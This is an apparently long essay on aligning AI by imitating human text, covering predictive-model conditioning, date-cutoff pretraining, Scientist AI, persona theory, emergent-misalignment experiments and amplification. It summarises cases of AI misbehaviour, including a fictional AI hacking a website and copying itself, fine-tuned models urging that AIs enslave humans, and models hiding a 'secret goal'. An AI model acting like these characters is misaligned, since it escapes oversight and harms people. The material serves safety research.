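These remedies probably reduce the risk for modest requests, but they work less well for the hardest ones, which are the reason for wanting a powerful model. They also aim only to ensure that the predicted author is human. The team think that human authors, even unusual ones, are fairly safe. But as earlier examples showed, human text includes the work of malicious people, so a careful user would also need to include evidence about the author's character.

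### When a model recognises its own words

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its prompt, so after a few paragraphs it is mostly continuing its own text. It carries on predicting the human author unless it can distinguish this text from human writing, in which case it may start to predict itself.

Prediction then no longer has a definite target. If the model is the author, it has to match its own distribution $q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q)=0$ whatever $q$ is. Any continuation it gives is a correct prediction of what it would have written. This is nearly the opposite of the frog-and-prize example of Ortega and his colleagues, in which a model wrongly treats its own choice as the expert's. Here the model correctly identifies the author, and accurate prediction no longer requires it to write like a person.

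Hubinger's team suspect that recognising machine text will often be easier than writing text that passes as human, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a model asked to write a page giving the prime factors of RSA-2048 can't find them, but it can multiply the numbers it has written and detect that the product is wrong. A real page announcing the factors would probably have got them right, so the mistake suggests that the page is fake.

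A similar problem arises if a model recognises a prompt as a prompt. It might then predict how a person would extend the prompt instead of what would follow if the events in it had happened. The team would like models to learn the simple habit of treating any input as though it had appeared in the training data and continuing it accordingly. They don't know whether training will produce this habit, but they expect AI companies to work on both problems because a model that only extends prompts or predicts itself is not much use. The companies have less commercial reason to care whether a good answer comes from a predicted person or a predicted AI.

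### How far beyond ordinary human ability?

The simplest remedy is to request no more than the model can do. A user can prepare a series of prompts that describe increasingly impressive work, try them in order, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Beyond that point the model has reached the limit of its ability, so a more ambitious prompt would only make it more likely to predict an AI author. For example, if a model can't solve alignment, a prompt stating that a solution exists won't improve its answer.

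Still, Hubinger and colleagues think that careful prompts might obtain work well beyond what an average person can do. They estimate that the upper limit, which they call the "max human" level, is what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. If no human group could do the work, its only plausible author is an AI, and no prompt can avoid that. So they don't present the method as a permanent solution. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will be below this level, and that people can use those models to help align the next ones.

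The estimate is a judgement about what people could do, not a measurement of any model. In some areas, machines have already passed the human limit. A model asked to predict human players can't produce the best modern chess, however talented the players are or however long they prepare. The limit is harder to locate in research, because nobody has seen what a perfectly organised group could do in five years.

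Prompts that ask a model to reason step by step make it considerably better at hard problems, but they need the same care. The team explain that these prompts help partly by making it more likely that the author is a good reasoner. As AIs become better reasoners than people, a good reasoner is increasingly likely to be an AI, so the prompt would also have to indicate that the author is human.

Predicting people also makes it harder for an assistant to be honest about being an AI. If a user asks whether it is human, the accurate prediction of a person's answer is "yes". The user could ask the model to predict a person pretending to be an AI, or have a second model rewrite the answers. Both workarounds are awkward, and a sufficiently odd setup could raise the probability the model assigns to an AI having written the text.

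### A model that takes itself for a villain

A model may also come to predict an AI because its situation resembles a story about one. The writer Gwern Branwen explored this in a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. Its main character is an AI called HQU, which learns to predict text and to earn rewards in games and on websites. HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that seizes power to make paperclips. Clippy's history closely matches HQU's, and HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy.

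HQU then works out that Clippy, after taking over, could set its own reward as high as it liked. That reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, so HQU begins to favour actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack. These actions are more likely if HQU is Clippy, so taking them raises the probability that it is. HQU eventually breaks into a badly written website and copies itself to another computer.

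Cohen and Hutter restate the story as an argument about imitators, in which a model trained on human text infers that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligence and continues that story to its end. They note that Branwen considers the scenario only plausible enough to discuss. They think the model is unlikely to make this inference, because "people on Earth wrote this" explains human text better and is also true. But someone could cause the confusion deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity.

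Their main reply is that a model imitating a person who writes a story about a superintelligence is no more dangerous than that person. The writer doesn't know how to take over the world. The story might describe a general strategy and its success, but it would not contain a working plan. If the writer's document were connected to the internet as they typed, nothing much would happen.

This is a good answer to the argument as Cohen and Hutter state it, but their version leaves out the reward that drives the takeover in the story. A reward maximiser multiplies the probability of a takeover by its reward, so if taking over is worth a billion ordinary rewards, a 0.001% chance of it is still worth 10,000. A pure imitator samples from its predictions without weighting them by reward, so at first it would act like Clippy only about once in 100,000 times. The loop in the story could still begin,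 though rarely, because one such action would become part of the imitator's prompt and make the next one more likely.

The reply also depends on the predicted author being human. If the model instead infers that it is continuing a record of what a real AI did, the right continuation is whatever that AI would do next. The prediction is then limited only by how well the model can work out what a capable AI would do, rather than by what a novelist knows. As in the argument about predicting a list of prime factors, the model may be able to work out things that no human author could. A prompt that contains working code and real replies from websites would look much more like such a record than like a novel.

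Even then, a model with human-level ability probably could not predict a successful plan to take over the world. It might still predict a successful theft or a working computer virus, since human authors can produce those. The reply therefore addresses extinction, the subject of Cohen and Hutter's paper, better than it addresses smaller harms.

### Text from before AI

Their remark that people wrote the data has also become less accurate. Text collected from the web in 2026 includes a good deal written by AI, including articles, code and conversations with chatbots. A model trained on it has to predict AI authors to do well. Most of that text comes from ordinary assistants, not hostile superintelligences, but the model can now predict an AI author without an unusual prompt. How the text describes AI behavior also matters, and the experiments in the next section examine this.

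Hubinger and colleagues suggested training only on text from before AI writing became common, which makes the model less likely to attribute a text to an AI that might already exist. If a model's data ends at a time when the probability of a superintelligent AI was one in a billion, then a text that people would write with probability one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of coming from the AI. However, the model must not have seen later text. If its data runs to 2022 and a user describes a nuclear war in 2020, the data contradicts the prompt, and the model may treat the prompt as fiction or as tampered evidence.

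Several groups have trained models entirely on old text, mostly for historical and scientific reasons. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in a blog post on the release, notes that text this old is out of copyright in the United States. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text extensively filtered by date. They also built a test from 2,344 historical events to measure the model's historical knowledge and check for information from after its cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918, and explains that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, unlike a modern model asked to write in an old style.

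There is some evidence that the cutoff works. Levine and his co-authors measured how surprising short descriptions of events from different years were to their kind of model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their report that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. We would expect this pattern if the model had little information about later events, although the training data could still include a few misdated documents.

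Training only on text from before a cutoff date leads to a shortage of data. By a common rule of thumb, which the Polish study uses, a model needs about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Talkie's 260 billion training tokens are exactly enough for its 13 billion parameters, but far too few for a frontier model. A 2020 cutoff would leave far more text than a 1930 cutoff, but also more discussion of advanced AI. Whatever the cutoff, the supply of earlier text hardly grows.

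Later training can also undo the separation. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf* page, the developers tuned the chat version by reinforcement learning, with a language model judging its answers. The judge was probably a modern model, and if so, its preferences influenced a system that had not been trained on modern text. Luo and his colleagues were more careful, restricting the answers in their tuning data to words found in historical sources.

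Excluding AI authors doesn't make the remaining authors trustworthy either. The Boing Boing writer found talkie well read and "full of bad ideas" from its period. A model of writing from 1930 would predict many people who sincerely held views that most readers today would find appalling. It also wouldn't help with AI alignment, since the authors it predicts had never seen an electronic computer.

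### What is true instead of what someone would say

All these remedies try to find a better author for the model to predict. Another approach is to stop predicting what any author would write. Bengio and his colleagues call their version "Scientist AI", which they described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and revised in their 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor. The earlier paper illustrates the problem with a prompt that tells a language model to make only true statements. A good predictor can't conclude that everything after this prompt is true, because people who receive such an instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes.

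The design records most training text as a claim that someone made, with the source and date. The statement "this drug works" on a company's web page becomes "this company claimed that the drug works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. The system also has a variable for whether the drug works. Its value is not in the training data, so the predictor has to estimate its probability from everything else.

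Suppose the drug has an even chance of working, and the probability that the company claims it works is 95% if it does and 90% if it doesn't. A model that predicts the company's next statement should give "it works" a probability of 92.5%. But the claim is very weak evidence, since the company would probably make it even if the drug didn't work, so it raises the probability that the drug works only from 50% to 51%. Suppose an independent trial gives a positive result for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A positive result would then raise the probability to 94%. Bengio's system is meant to report 51% before the trial result and 94% after it, while a language model that continues the company's web page would repeat the claim.

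This would reduce the problem of AI authors. If a hostile AI wrote a paper on alignment, the system would record that someone had made certain claims, and a user could ask how likely each one was to be true. Something still has to generate the claims, however. In the 2026 version, a component called the Explainer proposes possible explanations and intermediate steps, and the predictor evaluates them. Any longer search for ideas runs in ordinary code that people can inspect. The predictor also estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold.

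Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would cause serious harm even with this check in place. They group possible predictors into bands with similar loss. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training could raise that fraction. Then

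$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C\,R.$$

If one in a billion predictors is dangerous ($R$) and training could make them up to a thousand times more common ($C$), the chance of training a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The researchers expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause after release. Both expectations are reasonable, but nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the bound is only as reliable as these estimates.

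The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what the program that sorts claims from facts must do, but doesn't include that program. The researchers admit that they have only partly solved the problem of the diamond in the vault, because a network might contain knowledge that it never expresses in words.

It is also unclear whether the variable labelled "the drug works" would track whether the drug works. A variable that meant "experts believe the drug works" might predict what people write just as well, or better where experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues assume that the variable will usually track the truth, because a single fact can explain many different claims and measurements, but they say that experiments must confirm this. The assumption seems plausible in medicine, where trials provide direct evidence, but it is less convincing in history or politics, where nearly all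 the evidence consists of what people said.

The short-term plan brings back some of the problems the proposal is meant to avoid. It is to tune an existing frontier model to serve as a check on other AIs, and the tuned model might keep some of the human habits it had already learned. The longer-term plan is to train a new system from scratch. Even if that succeeds, a user could make the system part of a less safe one by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having another program carry out the answers.

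The method is also less informative about values than about drugs. "Torture is wrong" would enter the data as something a particular person said. If moral claims are true or false, the system might estimate how likely this one is to be true, but Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it would reach the right answer. If moral claims are neither true nor false, the system can report only who said what. Either way, people would still have to decide which harms the system should check for.

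## What values do models trained on human text show in experiments?

A chatbot's kind or cruel answer could reflect the human text its base model learned from, its later tuning, or both. Several recent experiments change one while keeping the other fixed.

### One network, many characters

In 2022, a writer called janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a model like GPT is more like the laws of physics than an agent with goals. The same physical laws apply to a saint and a murderer. Similarly, a base model applies one learned rule for continuing text, and any goals belong to the characters in the text.

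Janus was writing about base models. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, extend the idea to chatbots but don't claim it is original. To make a chatbot, developers format each conversation as a script with lines for a user and an "Assistant", and tune the network on the Assistant's lines. Marks and his co-authors think this mostly refines one of the many characters the base model can already write.

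In one experiment, researchers gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. The model has to represent David's ambition to write this, but it doesn't need any ambition of its own.

Some of the evidence comes from models speaking as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Tuning has no obvious reason to reward such statements, but they make sense if the Assistant is a character built largely from human ones. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

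The Assistant also seems to borrow from fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model added "making paperclips", the standard goal of a rogue AI in stories. Since the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, this doesn't show that Claude has one, but it does show that the model draws on stories about AI when it has to supply one.

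Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

The theory is hard to refute, however, because it could explain almost any inhuman behaviour. When a chatbot makes a mistake that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is simulating a human-like character imperfectly. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

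### What models read about AI

If the Assistant is a character, and the model has learned that this character is an AI, then training on text about AIs should affect how the Assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The four main models differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

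One of the four models trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on that text with most material about AI removed, which took out about 9% of the documents. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. The added documents described an AI in a high-stakes situation choosing either the good action or the bad one, and gave its reasons.

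The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had generated documents to match 2,671 questions but none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. Finally, they tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of bad choices when the prompt identifies the model as an AI.

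| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | Tuned model, matched questions | Tuned model, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Extra text about bad AIs | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Extra text about good AIs | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The text about good AIs had a large effect, which carried over to questions without matching documents, and most of the effect remained after tuning. The text also worked when added late in training. In another version, the researchers trained the finished base model on a final billion tokens, half of them about good AIs. Its rate of bad choices on the matched questions fell to 1%, and was 14% after tuning.

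The text about bad AIs made the base model slightly worse, but after tuning that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make it easier for tuning to remove. When the same kind of text came only near the end of training, the base models chose badly 67% to 74% of the time, and still did so 47% to 48% of the time after tuning.

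The model trained on ordinary web text scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from random choice. This may only mean that a small model can't predict well what an AI would do, so it doesn't show that web text teaches a model to be a bad AI. This model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so that tendency pulls the score towards 50%.

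It is also unclear whether the good documents taught anything as general as good character. They made little difference on a standard personality test, and tuning removed most of the differences in traits such as ruthlessness. Stories about admirable AIs helped much less than documents describing what an AI does in situations like those tested. The model may mainly have learned the right answer to a certain kind of question about AIs. That would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power.

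The researchers could do only one training run of each kind, and their models are too small to test on long tasks in which an AI takes actions. Other differences in training can matter about as much, since the existing open model OLMo 3 7B scored 14% on the matched questions with the same prompt. The extra documents also didn't protect tuned models from behaving badly in general after a small amount of bad training.

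### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a problem they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models. It also notes that two similar datasets didn't produce the effect, one containing secure code and the other containing insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching code was just as unsafe, but writing it no longer suggested anything bad about the writer.

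*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

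Wang's group also rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any. This made it broadly malicious too, although a reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written answer. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the broad bad behaviour was easy to produce, perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

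Marks and his co-authors explain these results as a change in the model's estimate of which character it is playing. On this view, an answer in the training data is evidence about who the Assistant is, just as a prompt is evidence about who wrote it. Training therefore gives more weight to characters likely to give that answer.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of one in a thousand that the programmer is malicious, and otherwise assumes the programmer is helpful. Suppose also that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in half of all programs, and a helpful one in 1% of them. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of malice rises to 71% after two examples and 99% after three. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it and the odds wouldn't change, which matches the result with the teaching dataset.

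But a careless programmer also leaves security holes. If careless programmers are ten times as common as malicious ones and leave holes just as often, carelessness remains ten times as likely however many examples the model sees. So the explanation works only if something in the answers suggests malice more than carelessness, and it isn't obvious what that is. Marks and his colleagues also think that treating tuning as only an update on evidence is somewhat too strong.

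### Looking for the villain inside

Wang's group looked for the change inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction $d$ in the network's activity $h$. Researchers can steer the network by replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha d$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it.

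The researchers found the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly tuned models improved their behaviour. Several of the other features were active on sarcasm.

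Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the work on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They tuned the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked each one eight open-ended questions 30 times. Another model graded between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after tuning on good advice.

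Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful tuning did. Among a million web documents, the ones that activated such features most included many depictions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic political pieces. The models' training data is secret, so it's unclear whether it included these documents, but the models probably learned from similar ones.

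Models tuned on the documents themselves, lightly edited to fit the format of a conversation, gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached this rate was often incoherent. GPT-4o-mini was then used to write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Tuning on these pairs produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with much less incoherence. The model that reached 10.4% gave 4.0% misaligned answers when tuned on pairs inspired by random documents, so both the subject matter and the format contributed.

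Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model learns a villainous character from human text, and that tuning then attaches this character to the Assistant's role. These models seem similar to a person who learns from crime fiction how murderers talk without becoming one. It is unclear whether the human documents failed because people wrote them or because they didn't read like answers to questions. Settling this would require paying people to write harmful answers in the usual format.

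### A new character or lost restraint?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. On this view, the model gives harmful answers because it has lost some of that training's effect, not because it has taken on a villain's character.

Wang's group found evidence that losing safety training does not fully explain the misalignment. OpenAI has an internal version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before tuning, it behaved badly in only a few areas. After tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did, although it had little safety training to lose. But when the researchers trained models with rewards instead, those without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the others. Safety training therefore seems to offer some protection, and losing it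 may be part of the problem.

The experiments on features fit both explanations. Vetter's group found that harmful tuning weakened features connected with refusing requests and with being an assistant. Strengthening one of these features in a harmfully tuned Llama model reduced its misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. The intervention may have restored the model's restraint. But a model playing a villain would also refuse less and be less likely to describe itself as an assistant, so a change of character would look much the same.

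Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation, based on how networks store information. A network has to represent more features than it has separate directions, so the features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens those it overlaps with. Training on bad advice may lead to malice because the features for the two overlap. This is compatible with the idea of a character, since the features might overlap because the traits they represent go together in the people described in the network's training text.

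Gupta and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual test as unrealistic and sensitive to details such as the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Vetter's team reply that the same kind of grader agreed with human graders on over 90% of answers in another study. This supports the grading, but eight questions are still a narrow basis for judging a model's values.

A change of character seems to me the best single explanation of the results from the teaching dataset and of the features that respond to villains. Bad characters seem to have gained weight in a mixture of characters, but the helpful Assistant still had most of the weight. Even the worst of Vetter's tuned models gave acceptable or incoherent answers about two thirds of the time, so it would be misleading to call these models villains.

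### How closely do models reproduce real people?

The Assistant isn't a copy of anyone, so these experiments don't show how well a model can reproduce a particular person. Park and colleagues tested this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. Using conditioning alone, they gave GPT-4o each transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

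The model matched the person's answers on 69% of questions from a long-running survey of social attitudes. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the researchers describe the model as 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The model was worse at predicting how generous or trusting people would be in games played for money. This gap matters for questions about values because opinions given in an interview are easier to copy than behaviour when something is at stake.

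Predictions also get worse the further a situation is from the information the model has. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built models of individuals from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the models with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's responses and their model's was only about 0.2.

The Centaur model, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to behavioural cloning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, added an option, or used a kind of task that was missing from the training data.

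Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding removed or changed the instructions for some tasks and found that Centaur often still predicted the original human choices. A person who hadn't seen the instructions couldn't have made those choices sensibly, so the model was probably relying on patterns in the earlier answers. The driving network that braked when it saw the brake light had the same weakness. Centaur predicts people well in experiments that resemble those in its data, but this doesn't show that it would act like a person elsewhere.

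### Values from text and values from tuning

Models trained to imitate human text also learn to imitate people's mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of superstition or popular myth. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models, which were better at predicting human text, including its myths, were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

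OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model of GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, but that training on human feedback improved its score a lot. Scores for later models are hard to interpret because the questions have been public for years. Alex Turner and a colleague also showed in 2025 that simple rules could pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without seeing the question.

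The GPT-4 result suggests that the base model already had much of the knowledge it needed to answer truthfully, and that tuning made it more likely to use it. Emergent misalignment looks similar, because it is easy to reverse. Wang's group took a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, using a little over a hundred examples. This reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to code. So little training could hardly have taught the model to behave well from scratch.

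Human text seems to give a model a wide range of characters and information about which traits go together, but it doesn't determine which character the model will adopt. Tice's experiments show that text, at least text about AIs, can influence that choice, but the results depended on about 1% of the data and on when the model was trained on it. This is much less than a stable set of human values. A developer who relied on imitation alone would depend on whatever the data happened to contain about the character the model was asked to play.

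The effects of tuning are mostly confined to the Assistant's role. When Marks and his colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it continued them as part of a data file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

But in another experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected how the model predicted a user's text. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose Claude's task. Heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict how the user would continue. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it usually favoured the side that led to the task Claude prefers. The base model usually gave each side about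 50%, which is the right prediction for a fair coin.

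## Can imitation be extended beyond the person imitated?

An accurate imitation of a trustworthy researcher would be no smarter than she is, but as software it could work faster, and its owners could run as many copies as their computers could hold. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen gave speed and numbers as his reasons for hoping that imitations could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. One commenter wanted to imitate AI safety researchers and have the imitations solve the remaining safety problems.

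### A million copies of one researcher

A million copies of a person running at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of work in every calendar year. A rough argument that this would be safe is that, if the copies do research as people do, they are at least as likely as people to find out how to build a safe AI, and they have far more time. The argument assumes that the copying is accurate and that the copies work in much the same way as the original.

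The second assumption soon becomes doubtful. If the copy runs at 100 times normal speed, a colleague who takes an hour to reply to an email keeps it waiting for about four days of its own time, and it completes a forty-year career in about five months of ordinary time. The recordings came from somebody who slept, saw her friends and expected to retire, so they don't show what she would do in her hundredth year of unbroken work. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently complicated uses to break even a faithful copy, because they would break the real person too.

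Operators could avoid very long runs by starting every copy from the same morning, giving it one day's work and passing its notes to the next. They could also put some of the same questions to the real researcher and compare the answers. Neither precaution reduces the risk that comes from running so many copies. If she would do something disastrous once in 10,000 years of work, she will probably never do it in her career, but the million copies would do it about 10,000 times a year. The copies would also share her misunderstandings, so having a thousand of them check a proof would do little to catch the kind of error she tends to miss.

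### Copying a person who has help

Imitative amplification tries to add ability as well as time. It works in rounds.

1. A person answers questions, and a model learns to copy her answers.
2. She answers harder questions, and can put smaller questions to the model along the way.
3. The model trains on the answers she gave with this help.
4. The improved model becomes her helper, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

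Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Each round trains the next model to match it:

$$M_{k+1}\approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k).$$

For example, she may be unable to prove a conjecture but see that it would follow from three simpler results. She gives each of these to the model, which has learned to do what she would do, including splitting the problem again. After training, the model should directly produce an answer that took her and her helpers many steps. Hubinger notes that the model can sometimes answer in her place, perhaps when it can predict her answer with high confidence.

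If the rounds converge, they reach a model with $M^*=\mathrm{Amp}(M^*)$. Christiano called this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In 2016 he considered it his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he saw plenty of problems with it. Training would reach it only with unlimited data, model capacity and time.

The equation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. If everyone in the tree passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The equation may also have several solutions, and in one of them every person might receive an answer so persuasive that she repeats it. To avoid both problems, each person has to ask questions that are in some definite sense smaller than the one she received.

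We can only guess how much such a tree could do. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant asked what ten levels of people could solve if each person had a day to think and could ask ten questions. Another participant guessed that this tree could get from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could refer one another to longer documents. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of work. The first participant was less hopeful, because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

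### Approval and debate

Hubinger prefers imitative amplification to two related methods because he knows what its optimum is. In approval-based amplification, a person uses the model's help to judge the model's own answer, and training maximises her approval. Every person in the resulting tree gets help from models that also maximise approval, so the optimum is a tree of people mixed with these models rather than a model that gives the answers HCH would approve of most. Hubinger considers this tree unsafe because people are often easy to fool.

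The person could write her own answer first and then rate how close the model came to it. In principle, this turns approval back into imitation. Hubinger doubts that it would work in practice, because the person still reads the model's answer before rating it, and a clever answer might change her mind about what she had meant.

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Each model has a reason to expose the other's tricks, which is meant to protect the judge. Hubinger objects that a false claim can be easier to defend than a true one, for instance because it offers fewer points to attack. He also says that nobody knows what perfect play looks like when superhuman debaters can say anything. With HCH, one can at least think about the individual people and how they work together.

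This is a real advantage for analysing the optimum, but a smaller one for trusting it. A commenter pointed out to Hubinger that human society is also made of people, and it often does things no intelligent person would have decided on. Another commenter thought designers could make approval and debate safer with similar restrictions, such as an automatic check that discards any answer outside a safe list.

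### When one answer in a thousand is wrong

Large trees also need very reliable people. Suppose someone splits a question into ten parts, her helpers split each part into ten, and their helpers do so once more. The tree then contains $1+10+100+1{,}000=1{,}111$ answers. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is

$$0.999^{1111}\approx 33\%.$$

One remedy is to give every question to three copies and pass up the majority's answer. This triples the work. If the copies' mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong on only about three questions in a million. But copies of one person share her blind spots, so the last column of the table assumes that every copy gets the same 0.01% of questions wrong, which is a tenth of her errors.

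| Times the question is split | Answers in the tree | All right, no checking | All right, three votes, independent errors | All right, three votes, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 98.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 89% | over 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 33% | 99.7% | 89% |
| 4 | 11,111 | 0.001% | 97% | 32% |

When the copies share errors, voting makes a tree about as reliable as an unchecked tree with one level fewer. More votes would hardly help, because all the copies agree on the remaining errors. Catching those would require a different kind of check, such as testing a formula on known cases. A wrong answer also doesn't always make the final one wrong, since the person who receives it may notice the mistake. If people caught and corrected 90% of the mistakes sent to them, the effect would be about the same as in the last column.

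*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that checking can make language models reliable over a very long task when their errors are mostly independent. The task was the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone that made one mistake per thousand moves would have essentially no chance of finishing. Language models instead voted on every step, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. After three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

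A few steps needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that the models' mistakes on those steps were correlated. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding answers with warning signs. Their result is good evidence that voting can keep a very long chain of work accurate. But the puzzle has a known solution that breaks into tiny, similar steps, whereas someone who wants to prove a new theorem first has to find the steps.

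### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to amplification, from a 2018 exchange with Christiano, applies even if every answer is correct. He compared the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The man doesn't understand Chinese, though the whole system might. Similarly, a crowd of good people could carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands. Their goodness would not affect what the program did, because nobody could tell whether it was doing good or harm.

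His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives and has no obvious everyday metaphor. He imagined helpers who each work for only one day, starting with just arithmetic and able to learn some algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent the method unless they were in effect running an AI program by hand. If they were, the safety of the whole system would depend on that program.

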